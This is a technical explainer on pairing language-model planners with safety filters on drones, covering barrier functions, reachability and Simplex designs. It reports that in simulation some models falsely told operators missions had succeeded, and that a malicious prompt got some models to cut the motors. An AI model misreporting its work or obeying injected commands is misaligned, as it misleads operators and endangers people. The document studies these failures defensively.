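# Language-model planners with safety filters on drones: how they are combined and where the guarantees fail

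## How a language model and a safety filter share control of a drone

A language-model planner is a large language model that turns an instruction in ordinary words into steps a robot can carry out. It can also be a vision-language model, which takes camera images as well as text. On a drone, the steps might be waypoints, a short program or a velocity. A safety filter is separate, much simpler software that runs after the planner. It checks each command against a mathematical description of what the drone must avoid, passes the command on if it is acceptable, and otherwise changes or replaces it.

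Engineers combine the two because only the language model can interpret an open-ended request and only the safety filter comes with a proof of safety. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of drones that follow spoken or written directions, gives the example of a request to fly past a collapsed bridge and look for people waving from rooftops. The filter's proof holds only under certain conditions, and most of the difficulty in the field comes from those conditions.

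### From an instruction to the motors

An operator might type "inspect the far side of the tower". The planner receives this instruction with an image or text description of the scene and returns, say, four waypoints that lead around the tower. It could also return velocities directly, which has drawbacks that the next section discusses.

Some language models answer much faster than others. In simulated flights in *Vision-Language Models as copilots for Autonomous UAV Navigation* (2026), the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision took 5.67 seconds on average and 8.36 seconds at worst. A drone moving at 2 m/s covers more than 11 metres in that average time. The language models in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) had median decision times between 0.65 and 3.05 seconds. Specialised models can be much quicker. The one in *FreqNav*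 (2026) takes 0.17 seconds per step on a ground server, not counting the time for the radio link.

A drone that stops to wait for the language model's next waypoints flies slowly. In the simulations of *AeroDASH* (2026), stop-and-wait flight averaged 0.148 m/s, against about 1.2 m/s when the model worked on the next stretch while the drone flew the current one. To keep the drone moving while the model works, a trajectory or velocity controller turns the latest waypoints into a steady stream of targets. In *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models as copilots* (2026), a rule-based program does this 30 to 50 times a second and slows the drone while the model is still working.

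The stream of commands can look more responsive than it is. *Physical AI* (2026) explains that interpolating between waypoints sends commands to the lower controller more often but doesn't make the model take in new observations more often. Two hundred successive commands may all be based on one image from five seconds ago.

The controller's command stream is the nominal command, which the drone would follow if no filter changed it. The safety filter sits between the controller and the autopilot and uses the current estimate of the drone's state instead of the planner's older information. The filter need not add much delay. In the MAVLink interface, the safety checks added 0.12 milliseconds, while the models took up to three seconds.

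The autopilot is the lowest layer. PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, samples most motion sensors 1,000 times a second and publishes the readings 250 times a second, so it publishes well over a thousand readings during one 5.67-second answer from the language model. PX4's *Controller Diagrams* show a cascade of controllers for multicopters. A position controller outputs a velocity, and a velocity controller turns that into an acceleration, which the software converts to thrust and tilt. An attitude controller then sets a rotation rate, and the innermost loop works to achieve it, but none of these loops has any representation of a tower.

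### Why nobody can certify the planner

Commercial aviation requires evidence of safety for any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021). Nobody can test a language model to that level, and proving it safe is not realistic either. Researchers have verified some neural-network controllers, but Hobbs and colleagues judge that the complexity of such systems often rules out rigorous guarantees.

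The model is hard to trust partly because its output is a random sample. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the policy of a vision-language-action model (one that outputs robot actions directly) as a probability distribution over actions, given the instruction and everything observed so far. The same request over the same scene can therefore produce different flights, and an early error can carry through a long sequence of actions. Switching off the random sampling would make the output repeatable but not necessarily correct. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) lists other reasons to treat neural networks as untrustworthy, including unfamiliar objects in the scene and tiny malicious changes to an image. Timing is another reason, because the hardware and software that run these networks are designed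 for good average speed, and the delay on any one answer can vary widely.

A more basic problem is that there may be no way to check whether a plan is correct. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, accepts this for complex controllers in general and proposes checking instead whether a command leads to a recoverable state, which can often be determined. The system runs a command that passes this check, even though it may be wrong, and rejects one that fails. A safety filter applies the check many times a second.

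### Safe sets and barriers

A state is recoverable if the vehicle, given its brakes and motors, can go on obeying the safety rule indefinitely from that state. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. The car still satisfies the rule "do not touch the wall", but braking cannot prevent a crash. They call the states that break no rule at this moment the constraint set, and the smaller set of recoverable states the safe set. A drone's state includes its velocity, so the set of safe positions around an obstacle shrinks as the drone speeds up.

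A safety filter has to make the safe set forward invariant, which means that a drone that starts in the set stays in it at all later times. Whether the set is forward invariant depends on both the drone and its controller. Even if some controller could keep the drone inside the set, the one in use may fly it out.

A barrier is a function h of the state x that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. For the tower, h could be the drone's distance from the structure minus a standoff of 3 metres. In the 1940s Nagumo proved that such a set is invariant exactly when h is not decreasing at any point on the edge (provided the gradient of h does not vanish there). This is awkward as a rule for flying because it doesn't restrict the drone until it reaches the edge. Forbidding h to decrease anywhere would be too strict, since the drone could then never move closer to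 the tower. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces this history to the modern condition, which lets h decrease, but at a maximum rate that shrinks as h nears zero.

Stating it requires a model of the drone, usually in the form

$$\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)\,u .$$

Here u is the command, f(x) is how the state changes with no command, and g(x) is how the command adds to that change. Engineers call such a model control-affine: the state may enter in any nonlinear way, but the command enters linearly. The rate of change of h then follows from the chain rule, and the barrier condition is

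$$\dot{h}(x,u) = \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)\,u\big) \;\ge\; -\alpha\big(h(x)\big),$$

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The function h qualifies as a control barrier function only if, at every state in the safe set, at least one command within the drone's limits satisfies this inequality. The theorem in Ames and colleagues is that any sufficiently smooth controller that obeys the condition everywhere in the set makes the set forward invariant. If the condition also holds some way outside the set, a drone that noise pushes slightly over the edge will drift back.

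The filter picks its command by solving a small optimisation problem at each step:

$$u^{*} = \arg\min_{u\in U}\ \|u-u_{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)\,u\big)\ge -\alpha\big(h(x)\big).$$

The filter picks the command closest to the nominal one from those that the drone can produce (the set U) and that meet the barrier condition. The objective is quadratic and the barrier condition is linear in u, so if the limits on the command are also linear, this is a quadratic program, which onboard computers solve quickly. If the nominal command already meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

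In a hypothetical example, let u be the drone's speed towards the tower, so that h falls at the rate u, and let α(h) = 0.5h per second. The condition becomes u ≤ 0.5h. At 13 metres from the tower, h is 10 and the drone may approach at up to 5 m/s. At 5 metres, h is 2 and the filter reduces a nominal command of 4 m/s to 1 m/s. At 3 metres, the permitted approach speed is zero. The filter does not change any sideways component of the command, because sideways motion does not affect h.

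The example assumes that the drone can change its speed instantly, but a real quadrotor has to tilt and accelerate, so the barrier must leave room for braking. Finding a valid h is generally the hard part. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these methods, gives systematic constructions for certain classes of dynamics but no universal formula.

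The filter also does not help the drone complete its task. If the planner draws a route straight through the tower, the drone ends up 3 metres short of it, safe but unable to finish the route. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have distinguished "safety", which means that bad things do not happen, from "liveness", which means that good things eventually do. The barrier theorem covers only safety.

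### Three kinds of filter

Barrier filters like those just described adjust the command, usually smoothly. Two other common designs are also called "safety filters" but intervene differently.

One predicts reachable sets, the states the drone could get to from where it is. In the most thorough version, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the engineer computes in advance a value for every state: the smallest clearance from danger that the drone would suffer if it took the best possible evasive action from then on. With l(x) as the clearance at state x, this is

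$$V(x) = \sup_{u(\cdot)}\ \min_{\tau\ge 0}\ l\big(x(\tau)\big).$$

The states where V is at least zero make up the largest safe set for the model. The filter leaves the nominal command unchanged until V reaches zero, then substitutes the evasive one. In principle, no other safety filter restricts the planner less. However, Wang and colleagues point out that a planner that keeps steering towards the edge of this set causes rapid switching and erratic motion. The classical method also computes V on a grid of states, which is practical only for models with few dimensions.

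A variant that needs less computation predicts the set of states the drone could reach from its present state, allowing for disturbances. If that set touches an obstacle, the filter rejects the plan. Approximation errors accumulate and enlarge the set, so the filter may reject safe plans. Some versions derive the prediction from flight data, which matters later for checking that a safe command exists.

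In the Simplex arrangement, a complex controller runs the system, and a simple trusted one takes over completely when the system nears the limit of what the trusted one can handle. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, developed it so that factories could upgrade control software without stopping the plant. They demonstrated it on an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless software keeps balancing it. They invited audience members to put arbitrary bugs into the control program while it ran, and the control got no worse. According to Sha, the Boeing 777 uses a similar principle, in that its sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a secondary controller, derived from the older 747, can stabilise.

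On a drone, the trusted controller might just brake to a hover. The switching rule needs more care. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) predict a wheeled delivery robot's state one step ahead under the untrusted controller. If that state lies outside the region where the trusted controller is both stable and safe, the trusted controller takes over and keeps control for a minimum dwell time. Without the dwell time, the system could switch back and forth between the controllers and become unstable, even if each controller is stable alone.

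The three overlap. A Hamilton–Jacobi filter that switches to an evasive command behaves much like Simplex, and a barrier can serve as the test that triggers a switch.

### What no longer depends on the planner

All three designs support the same central claim, which Hobbs and colleagues make about run-time assurance, the practice of monitoring an untrusted controller and overriding it when necessary. They state that a verified filter guarantees safety for the whole system, for all time, "regardless of the chosen primary controller". The proof therefore still holds if the planner is wrong, compromised or replaced by another model. Their opening example has a human in the planner's place. In May 2016, an F-16 student pilot passed out in a turn, and the jet went into a dive. Without having to identify the cause of the dive, an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up with less than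 3,000 feet to spare.

The claim is true as a theorem, and it moves the burden of proof onto everything that is not the planner. For a drone it needs at least these conditions:

- The model of the drone's motion matches the real drone, or the filter allows for the difference.
- At every moment, some command within the drone's physical limits satisfies all the constraints.
- The state and the obstacles that the filter receives are the true ones, within known error.
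- The filter computes its command, and the drone acts on it, in time.
- The constraints describe the hazards that actually matter.

Sha also requires that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the filter. Nesti and colleagues meet this requirement by running the neural network and the safety functions in two isolated domains on the same chip. Even when all these conditions are met, Hobbs and colleagues still expect some level of confidence in the primary controller.

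### Swarm-GPT and its successors

*Swarm-GPT* (Jiao, Patel and colleagues, 2023) was an early system to combine a language model with a safety filter on real drones, which it used to choreograph drone shows. The language model, GPT-3.5, received the beat times of a song and wrote a timed list of waypoints for each drone. The safety filter, a trajectory optimiser, then found collision-free paths that stayed as close to those waypoints as the drones' speed and thrust limits allowed. In 97 simulated trials, 21.65% of the language model's trajectories were free of collisions before optimisation, and all of them were afterwards.

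The prompt had already told the model to keep the drones apart and had given it their speed limits, so the low figure is decent evidence that instructions alone were not enough. It is a poor guide to how often a 2026 model would fail. The 100% comes from simulation, and Jiao and colleagues note that real flights bring uncertainties that their filter did not model, although they also flew the system at three live events. In a detail that anticipates a good deal of later work, a preliminary step had to pull apart waypoints that lay too close together, because the optimiser would otherwise have started from a collision and found no solution.

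The layered design now appears with several kinds of planner. Some language models write programs in a small drone-specific language. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) credits this method with cutting response times to below half a second. Others call the drone's functions one at a time, as in the MAVLink interface. Vision-language-action models such as *OpenFlyV2* (2026) run on the drone and predict waypoints for a low-level flight controller to track. The layer between the planner and the motors also varies. In FreqNav, it is a flight controller that enforces the limits of the flight envelope but does not prove that the drone will avoid obstacles. *SAGE-LLM* (2026) applies a barrier-based check to the language model's decisions.

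## Choosing what the language model may output

The planners described so far output anything from a single function call to a whole program. Engineers have to choose the form of the output early because it determines how much they can check before the drone flies. They can test every manoeuvre if the language model can only choose among six, but they can't test every program it might write. The drawback of allowing only a few manoeuvres is that the drone can't carry out some reasonable requests.

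A strict format doesn't make the output correct. A planner that can answer only "left" or "right" may still answer "left" when there is a wall on the left, so every kind of output needs some checking in flight.

### One manoeuvre from a fixed library

The most restricted planner picks one manoeuvre at a time from a short list. *Aero-VPA* (2026) has six: cruise, avoid sideways, avoid vertically, turn to look around, approach, and brake to a hover. It uses a small neural network to choose, but a language model could use the same list. The safety override also commands braking to a hover, so the fallback is a manoeuvre the drone already uses in normal flight. The options can also be more abstract, such as the directional actions in SAGE-LLM or the tactical roles that planners for several drones sometimes assign. Later sections discuss both.

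Engineers can test every manoeuvre on the list before flight, at different speeds and in different winds, and software can reject any answer from the language model that is not on the list. They can't know in advance whether a manoeuvre will fit the space around the drone, but they can do part of that check before flight. The planner that produces training examples for *Neural-Primitive* (2026) stores, with each candidate trajectory, the small cubes of space that the trajectory passes through. Once it knows where the current obstacles are, it discards every trajectory that passes through an occupied cube. This lookup is quick but depends entirely on the obstacle map.

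A system built at the University of Texas at Arlington in 2026 gives a language model a library of this kind. At each decision step, the model receives the drone's state, the positions of tracked objects and the mission, and picks one manoeuvre and its parameters from a small verified set. A lower-level model predictive controller then steers the drone around obstacles in the horizontal plane. It repeatedly optimises a short sequence of future commands and executes only the first. In a simulation with this controller switched off, the drone hit an obstacle that the language model had correctly declared, so restricting the model to verified manoeuvres was not enough to keep the drone's path safe.

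The Arlington design has two weak points. Its obstacle avoidance is soft, so the optimiser may choose a path too close to an obstacle if it scores every alternative as worse. The controller also gets its obstacles from the language model, so it cannot deliberately avoid one that the model leaves out. A filter with its own sensing would not depend on the planner in this way. Choosing one manoeuvre at a time does allow for corrections, however. The soft controller tended to stop slightly off target, and the language model then chose another manoeuvre to close the gap, without being programmed to do so.

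### A typed list of tool calls

A tool call is a request to run a named function, such as "take off", with arguments such as an altitude. In a typed call, each argument has a declared form, so ordinary software can reject a call with a missing number or an unknown function. The language model can combine calls into missions that nobody listed in advance, but it cannot do anything that it has no tool for.

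*PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026) describes a planner of this kind for drones that run the PX4 autopilot. The system first collects the drone's recent states and a list of detected objects with their 3D positions. One call to the language model turns these and the user's request into a plan, with a written explanation and an ordered list of tool calls. If the user asks the drone to take off to 5 metres and then move 3 metres forward, the calls are takeoff(5) and forward(3). An executor then runs the calls in order without consulting the model again.

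A separate service checks each motion command before it reaches the autopilot. If the requested altitude is outside the permitted band, the service clamps it to the nearest permitted altitude and lets the flight continue. If the target is outside a horizontal geofence around the take-off point, the service aborts the call and reports a failure. After any tool failure, the language model gets a fresh snapshot of the scene and writes a new plan, up to a limited number of times.

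Both checks are simple geometry that engineers can verify without knowing anything about the language model. They are also very narrow. Uysal and colleagues relate them to the collision-avoidance criterion of a safety benchmark for language-model drones, but a drone can hit a wall or a person while staying inside the fence and the altitude band. Clamping could even cause a crash. If the planner outputs an altitude of 40 metres to clear a 35-metre building and the limit is 30 metres, the clamped command satisfies the altitude rule but sends the drone into the building.

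Uysal and colleagues ran PEACE in simulation on 108 written requests, ranging from take-off and landing to deliberate safety violations. They count eight categories of request but list nine. They say they did not intend a quantitative benchmark, and they give no success rates, so their results show how the system fails but not how often.

They describe three failure modes. Sometimes the language model writes a plan that breaks the required format or a mission rule, and validation rejects it. Sometimes the vision system cannot find the requested object or tell how far away it is. The planner then avoids acting on the uncertain detection, and if the uncertainty persists, the search fails. In the remaining failures, the safety service aborts the mission, as designed.

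A plan written all at once also goes out of date when the target moves or a new obstacle appears, and PEACE responds only if a tool call fails as a result. Uysal and colleagues warn that in a mission with several dependent steps, one undetected failure can ruin every step after it.

*An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* provides firmer quantitative evidence for typed calls, from a system in which the language model stays involved throughout the flight. Its server has 98 tools and checks calls against limits on altitude, speed and position. In 110 simulated trials, the prompt was to fly to a point 50 kilometres away. The models declined in 48 trials, the server blocked the attempt in the other 62, and no drone left the permitted zone.

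The same checks did much less to make missions succeed. Of 1,037 scored trials of all kinds, 123 failed. In the largest group of failures, 20 trials, the model sent the next command without checking that the drone had arrived. The tool's "success" meant only that the drone had accepted the command. Every call was valid, and each time the model told the operator that the mission had succeeded.

Types also don't prevent mistakes about meaning. An altitude in metres may be measured from sea level or from the take-off point, and the interface's own code mixed up the two five times, turning "20 m above home" into a command to fly underground. If a mission never needs a dangerous function, leaving it off the list of tools is safer than guarding it with a confirmation step. In simulation, when a malicious prompt told the models to cut the motors, some of them completed the server's confirmation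 procedure correctly and did so. The limits on altitude, speed and position always held.

Small models may not keep to the format. In *Taking Flight with Dialogue* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave valid commands 38% of the time, and the best combination of models completed 40% of the missions. These are old, small models. Software can now enforce a format by blocking any output that would break it, but a correctly formatted command may still not be sensible.

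### A flight style

The language model can choose how the drone flies instead of where it goes. In Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' *VLM-MPPI* (2026), the model picks one of six behaviours: take the shortest path, stay in the centre of free space, keep to the left, keep to the right, fly high, or fly aggressively. A user might say "fly along the right side", and the destination would stay the same.

The planner underneath uses model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which searches for a good trajectory by random sampling. For each behaviour, it takes the current command sequence, adds random changes to make 128 variants of 32 steps each, and simulates the result of every variant. It then averages the changes, giving far more weight to the variants with low cost. The cost for behaviour k is

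$$J^{(k)} = J_{\text{nav}} + J_{\text{coll}} + \lambda\,J_{\text{guide}}^{(k)},$$

where the first term rewards progress to the goal, the second penalises closeness to obstacles, and the third expresses the style. For example, the style term for keeping left penalises the drone for drifting to the right. The planner draws the six resulting trajectories as coloured lines on the camera image, and a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, picks one.

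The model took 2.4 to 2.9 seconds on average to choose. Meanwhile, the planner kept updating the trajectory 20 times a second in the last chosen style. The system drew the candidates starting from where it expected the drone to be when the answer arrived, so that the picture would still be current.

Zhang and colleagues ran 30 simulated flights with the language model, five in each style, and another 30 with a real quadrotor in a 7 by 4 metre room. The real flights covered only three of the styles, at about 0.35 m/s, and none ended in a collision. In simulation, the fifth-percentile clearance was only 2 to 4 centimetres above the collision threshold, depending on the style, and the closest 5% of readings may have been closer than that.

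The paper describes the trajectories as collision-free by construction, but the equation doesn't guarantee this, because collision is only one cost in a sum. A large enough penalty usually keeps the drone away from obstacles, but it isn't a constraint that every trajectory must satisfy. Also, if half the good variants pass to the left of a pillar and half to the right, their average may run into it. Biasing each style towards one side makes this less likely.

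With only six styles, engineers can test each one thoroughly before flight. The drone still needs an in-flight clearance check that applies to every style. The aggressive style keeps a smaller distance from obstacles, so a language model that selects it also reduces a safety margin. A filter with its own fixed margin would enforce the same minimum clearance whichever style the model selects.

### Motion primitives and waypoints: SwarmGPT

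A waypoint is a position the drone should reach, often at a given time. A motion primitive is a ready-made pattern, such as a spiral, with a few parameters such as speed and radius. *SwarmGPT* (Schuck, Dahanaggamaarachchi and colleagues, 2025) compares the two in a successor to the 2023 drone-show system. GPT-4 received the beat times, loudness and chords of a song and designed a choreography, either as coordinates for every drone at each beat or as a sequence drawn from 12 primitives.

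With primitives, the language model handles far fewer numbers. It might specify a rotation by a certain angle between two beats, and a formula then calculates every drone's path. Simple checks catch missing beats, missing waypoints, primitives that do not exist, and parameters that break physical limits. If a check fails, the system sends the language model an error report and prompts it to correct the plan, at most twice in the tests of this feature.

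Schuck and colleagues tested 15 performances for each swarm size. When the language model output waypoints, about 50% of the designs succeeded for 10 drones and fewer than 20% for 50 drones, and the success rate eventually fell to zero as the swarms grew. When it output primitives, the success rate started at around 85% and was still about 65% for 200 simulated drones. Self-correction raised this rate to between 85% and 100%. The average response time stayed at about 7.5 seconds.

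In these percentages, a design counts as successful if its syntax was correct and it never gave two drones the same target position at the same time. The percentages don't measure flight safety, because a successful design could still contain near misses or impossible accelerations, which were left to the safety filter.

The filter looks a short time ahead and solves an optimisation problem for each drone. In slightly simplified form, it is

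$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{u}\quad & \sum_i \alpha\,\big\|p_{i+1}^{(D)}\big\|^2+\beta\,\big\|u_i^{(D)}\big\|^2\\
\text{subject to}\quad & x_{i+1}=A x_i+B u_i\\
& p_s=r(t_s)\\
& \|\dot p_i\|\le v_{\max}\\
& f_{\min}\le\|\ddot p_i+\mathbf{g}\|\le f_{\max}\\
& \big\|p_i-p^{*}_{j,i}\big\|^2_{\Theta_j^{-1}}\ge 1 \quad\text{for every nearby drone } j .
\end{aligned}
$$

Here p is the drone's position, x its position and velocity together, and u the position that the filter sends to the drone's controller. The superscript (D) stands for a higher time derivative, so minimising the sum makes the motion smooth. The first constraint is a model of how the drone responds to commands. The next makes the drone reach the choreography's positions r at the right times. The constraints after that limit its speed and motor thrust, with **g** accounting for gravity. The last one keeps the drone outside an ellipsoid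 around each neighbour. The ellipsoid also accounts for downwash, the air that the rotors push downwards.

The filter can't always satisfy all these conditions at once. If the planner sends two drones to the same point at the same beat, no trajectories can meet both the timing and separation conditions. The separation condition also makes the problem non-convex, so a solver may fail to find a solution that exists. Schuck and colleagues note that infeasible plans may keep the filter from converging, especially in large swarms. Better plans also need less correction. With 20 drones, the filter moved the trajectories by an average of 8.49 cm when the planner output primitives and 23.02 cm when it output waypoints.

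A show built from individually safe primitives can still be unsafe. An engineer can design a rotation or a wave so that the drones keep their distance from start to finish, but that guarantee doesn't cover the flight from the last formation of one primitive to the first positions of the next. If a circle ends and each drone's next place is on the opposite side, the straight paths all cross in the middle, and the drones arrive there at the same time. A single drone has a similar problem if one manoeuvre ends at full speed and the next assumes a start from hover.

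Schuck and colleagues flew up to 20 real drones, tracking them with cameras around the room. They calculated the filtered trajectories before take-off to avoid delays and make sure the optimisation converged. This approach suits a drone show because the music, the arena and the other drones are all known in advance. A search drone in an unfamiliar building would have to solve the same kind of problem in flight.

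### Waypoints for a single drone

Waypoints are easier for a language model to handle when it plans for a single drone, because it doesn't have to coordinate a swarm. Software can check each waypoint against a geofence, and against a map if there is one, but it can't verify from the waypoints alone that the drone will fly safely between them. *AeroAct* (2026) points out that discrete moves and high-level waypoints leave out a quadrotor's continuous dynamics, such as the momentum that carries it wide in a turn.

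In *VLN on the Fly*, Tayar, Tommaselli and colleagues (2026) simplify the task by having a small vision-language model on the drone choose a region of the camera image instead of giving coordinates. The model names one of nine regions, such as top left, or reports that the target is not visible. The software uses the median depth in that region to calculate a 3D goal. A supervisor accepts the goal only if it lies within fixed bounds and three successive answers agree. A conventional planner then looks for a feasible path around the obstacles in its map.

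The drone reached its target in 13 of 15 indoor flights. In six further flights among obstacles, it reached the target three times and stopped just outside the success radius once. In the other two, the supervisor never released a goal, so the drone made no attempt. None of the six flights had a collision.

The coarse answer also helped with measuring depth. When Tayar and colleagues replayed their recordings, a single pixel gave a valid depth in only about 15% of the frames, while the median over one of the nine regions always gave a valid goal. However, the checks could not verify that the goal was the right object, so a drone could fly safely to the wrong one. When asked for a fire extinguisher that was not in the scene, the model correctly reported it missing in 66% of the frames. In the rest, it named a region, usually the one with the rubbish bin.

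### Free code

Code lets the language model use loops and conditions. For example, a program can make the drone search an area in lanes and switch to following a person as soon as the camera detects one. Before flight, software can find syntax errors and calls to functions that do not exist. But no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever command a dangerous position.

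*AeroEval* (Astu, Rabha and Simmhan, 2026) measures how much the simple checks miss. The system checks the syntax and the function calls, then uses a language model to check whether the code matches the request. It then runs the program in a simulator and uses another language-model call to judge the recorded flight. Of 293 generated programs, 151 passed the checks on the code, but only 48 passed the whole process. When Astu and colleagues used only the code checks, delivery programs that had passed flew into a building in 8 of 10 runs.

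Sending the errors back to the language model for correction raised the share of missions with an acceptable program from 34% for a single attempt to 88%. However, the final judge accepted 3 of the 12 flights that human experts had rejected, so it was less reliable than these figures suggest. It checked for collisions using a written description of the buildings and a list of positions. A language model is a poor choice for this task because ordinary software could calculate the distances exactly.

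Astu and colleagues do not claim a formal guarantee. A simulated flight tests one path through the program, and a different camera detection may make the program take another. The filter therefore has to check every command the program issues in flight. The small drone-specific languages mentioned earlier are a useful compromise. TypeFly, which *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* reviews, limits programs to a few commands such as takeoff, move, rotate and sense, so they are easier to inspect. A planner can also express a mission in temporal logic, which software can check and repair, as the section on impossible plans explains.

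### Velocities and motor commands

A planner that outputs velocities can move the drone almost without restriction. Engineers can set a maximum speed before flight but little else, because there is no plan to inspect. The survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) lists numerical errors and a weak grasp of physical dynamics among the problems of direct control. Models that specialise in actions also make errors. *VLA-AN* (2025) warns that noise and bias in generated actions may cause collisions in confined spaces, and it adds a geometric module that bends the path away from obstacles.

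Response speed is another limit. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026), the four strongest models took between 1.4 and 3.5 seconds per action. All four could identify the target, but the faster ones kept up better with a moving target.

One advantage of velocities is that a barrier filter can use them directly as its nominal command. *Zero-Shot, Safe and Time-Efficient UAV Navigation via Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2026) demonstrates this with a reinforcement-learning agent instead of a language model. The agent proposes a horizontal velocity, and the filter corrects it using barriers around the obstacles and along the four edges of the workspace. A further condition draws the drone towards its destination.

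A language model that needs more than a second per answer cannot output motor commands, because a quadrotor must correct its attitude hundreds of times a second. The learned controllers that do this are tiny. The one in VLN on the Fly has 2,084 parameters and runs on the flight controller.

### The output types compared

The table assumes that a separate filter with its own obstacle data runs below the planner in every case.

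| Output | What engineers can check before flight | What the system must check in flight | What flexibility the drone loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One manoeuvre from a library | Each manoeuvre at many speeds and in many winds | Whether the manoeuvre fits the free space now | Any motion that is not on the list |
| Typed tool calls | Format, argument limits and, for a complete plan, the order of calls | Obstacles, arrival at each target, and changes since the plan | Any action without a tool |
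| Flight style | Each style in typical scenes | Clearance, with a margin that no style can reduce | Choice of destination by the language model |
| Motion primitives | Shape, spacing and speed across the permitted parameters | Transitions, and how well the drone follows the path | Patterns outside the library |
| Waypoints | Bounds and spacing, plus the route if a map exists | The path between points, including momentum and new obstacles | Fine control of the motion between points |
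| Free code | Syntax, function names and behaviour in simulated cases | Every command, including those from untested branches | Very little, apart from functions that the drone lacks |
| Velocities or motor commands | Maximum values only | Every command, at the rate of the controller | None in principle, though slow answers rule out most uses |

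## Writing the safety constraint for a real quadrotor

A constraint that assumes a drone can change speed instantly, as in the tower example, may let a real quadrotor fly too fast to stop in time. One fixed obstacle is enough to show the problem and the main ways to correct it.

Let d be the drone's distance from the centre of the obstacle, and D the radius of a keep-out zone around that centre. The zone has to cover the obstacle and the drone's size, plus a margin. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments under Acceleration Limits* (Rahmadiansah, 2026) adds 0.25 metres for the drone and a 0.45-metre margin to each obstacle's radius. Let s be the closing speed, the rate at which d shrinks. A drone that circles the obstacle at a constant distance has a closing speed of zero, however fast it flies.

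### A barrier for a drone that changes speed instantly

If the drone obeys velocity commands at once, the barrier can have the same form as in the tower example:

$$h = d - D .$$

With α(h) = αh, where α is now a constant, the barrier condition becomes

$$s \le \alpha\,(d-D).$$

Suppose the drone is 5 metres from the centre, D is 1 metre and α is 2 per second. The filter then permits a closing speed of up to 2 × 4 = 8 m/s. In this model the drone never enters the zone, because the condition implies that h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−αt), which stays positive.

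Now suppose the drone can brake at no more than a = 5 m/s². Stopping from 8 m/s takes 8²/(2 × 5) = 6.4 metres, and only 4 metres are left. Even if the drone brakes at its maximum from now on, it enters the keep-out zone at √(8² − 2 × 5 × 4) ≈ 4.9 m/s. To stay under the falling speed limit, it would have to brake at αs = 16 m/s², more than three times its maximum. The proof is correct for a model with no braking limit, so it doesn't apply to this drone.

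A smaller α helps only up to a certain distance. The permitted speed grows in proportion to d − D, while the speed from which the drone can still stop grows only with its square root. The two speeds are equal at a distance of 2a/α² from the zone, which is 2.5 metres for α = 2 and 10 metres for α = 1. Beyond that distance, the filter permits speeds from which the drone can't stop in time, while closer in it is stricter than it needs to be.

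The effect of α also depends on the formula for h. Rahmadiansah uses squared distances, h = d² − D², which makes the speed limit α(d² − D²)/(2d). With the same numbers, that gives 4.8 m/s instead of 8 m/s. An engineer who takes α from one paper and h from another gets a filter that neither paper tested.

### A barrier that accounts for braking

At a constant deceleration a, the drone needs s²/(2a) metres to stop. It can stop outside the keep-out zone if this is at most d − D, or equivalently if s is at most √(2a(d − D)). The braking barrier is the difference between that limit and the actual closing speed:

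$$h = \sqrt{2a\,(d-D)} - s .$$

At 5 metres from the centre, the limit is √40 ≈ 6.32 m/s. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016) used this barrier to keep ground robots from hitting each other. It added the two robots' braking limits, since both can brake. Near a fixed obstacle, only the drone's braking limit counts.

The filter's command is now an acceleration. Let b be its component directly away from the obstacle. If the drone is flying straight at the obstacle, s falls at the rate b, and differentiating h gives

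$$\dot h = b - \frac{a\,s}{\sqrt{2a\,(d-D)}} .$$

The barrier condition therefore requires

$$b \;\ge\; \frac{a\,s}{\sqrt{2a\,(d-D)}} - \alpha h .$$

At s = 6 m/s, the fraction is 5 × 6/6.32 ≈ 4.74, and h is about 0.32. With α = 1 per second, the filter requires braking of at least 4.42 m/s². The drone can brake at 5 m/s², so it can meet this requirement.

Full braking satisfies the condition everywhere in the safe set outside the zone's edge, because s is at most √(2a(d − D)) there, which makes the fraction at most a. The velocity-level barrier does not guarantee this for a drone with limited braking.

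Sideways motion at speed v reduces the required braking by v²/d, where d is the distance to the obstacle's centre, because a drone that flies past an obstacle in a straight line stops getting closer without braking. At 3 m/s sideways and 5 metres from the centre, the requirement falls by 1.8 m/s² to 2.62 m/s². The condition stays linear in the acceleration, so the filter can still solve a quadratic program.

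Ames and colleagues give a general method for building a barrier from an evasive manoeuvre, such as braking or a swerve. They let h be the smallest clearance the drone would have if it started the manoeuvre now. Under mild conditions, this h is a valid barrier, and the manoeuvre itself is always an acceptable command. For full braking, h is d − D − s²/(2a), which describes the same safe set as the braking barrier. If a more complicated manoeuvre has no such formula, the filter has to simulate it and estimate the gradient of h numerically, which takes a lot of computation when the state has many variables.

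### Relative degree and higher-order barriers

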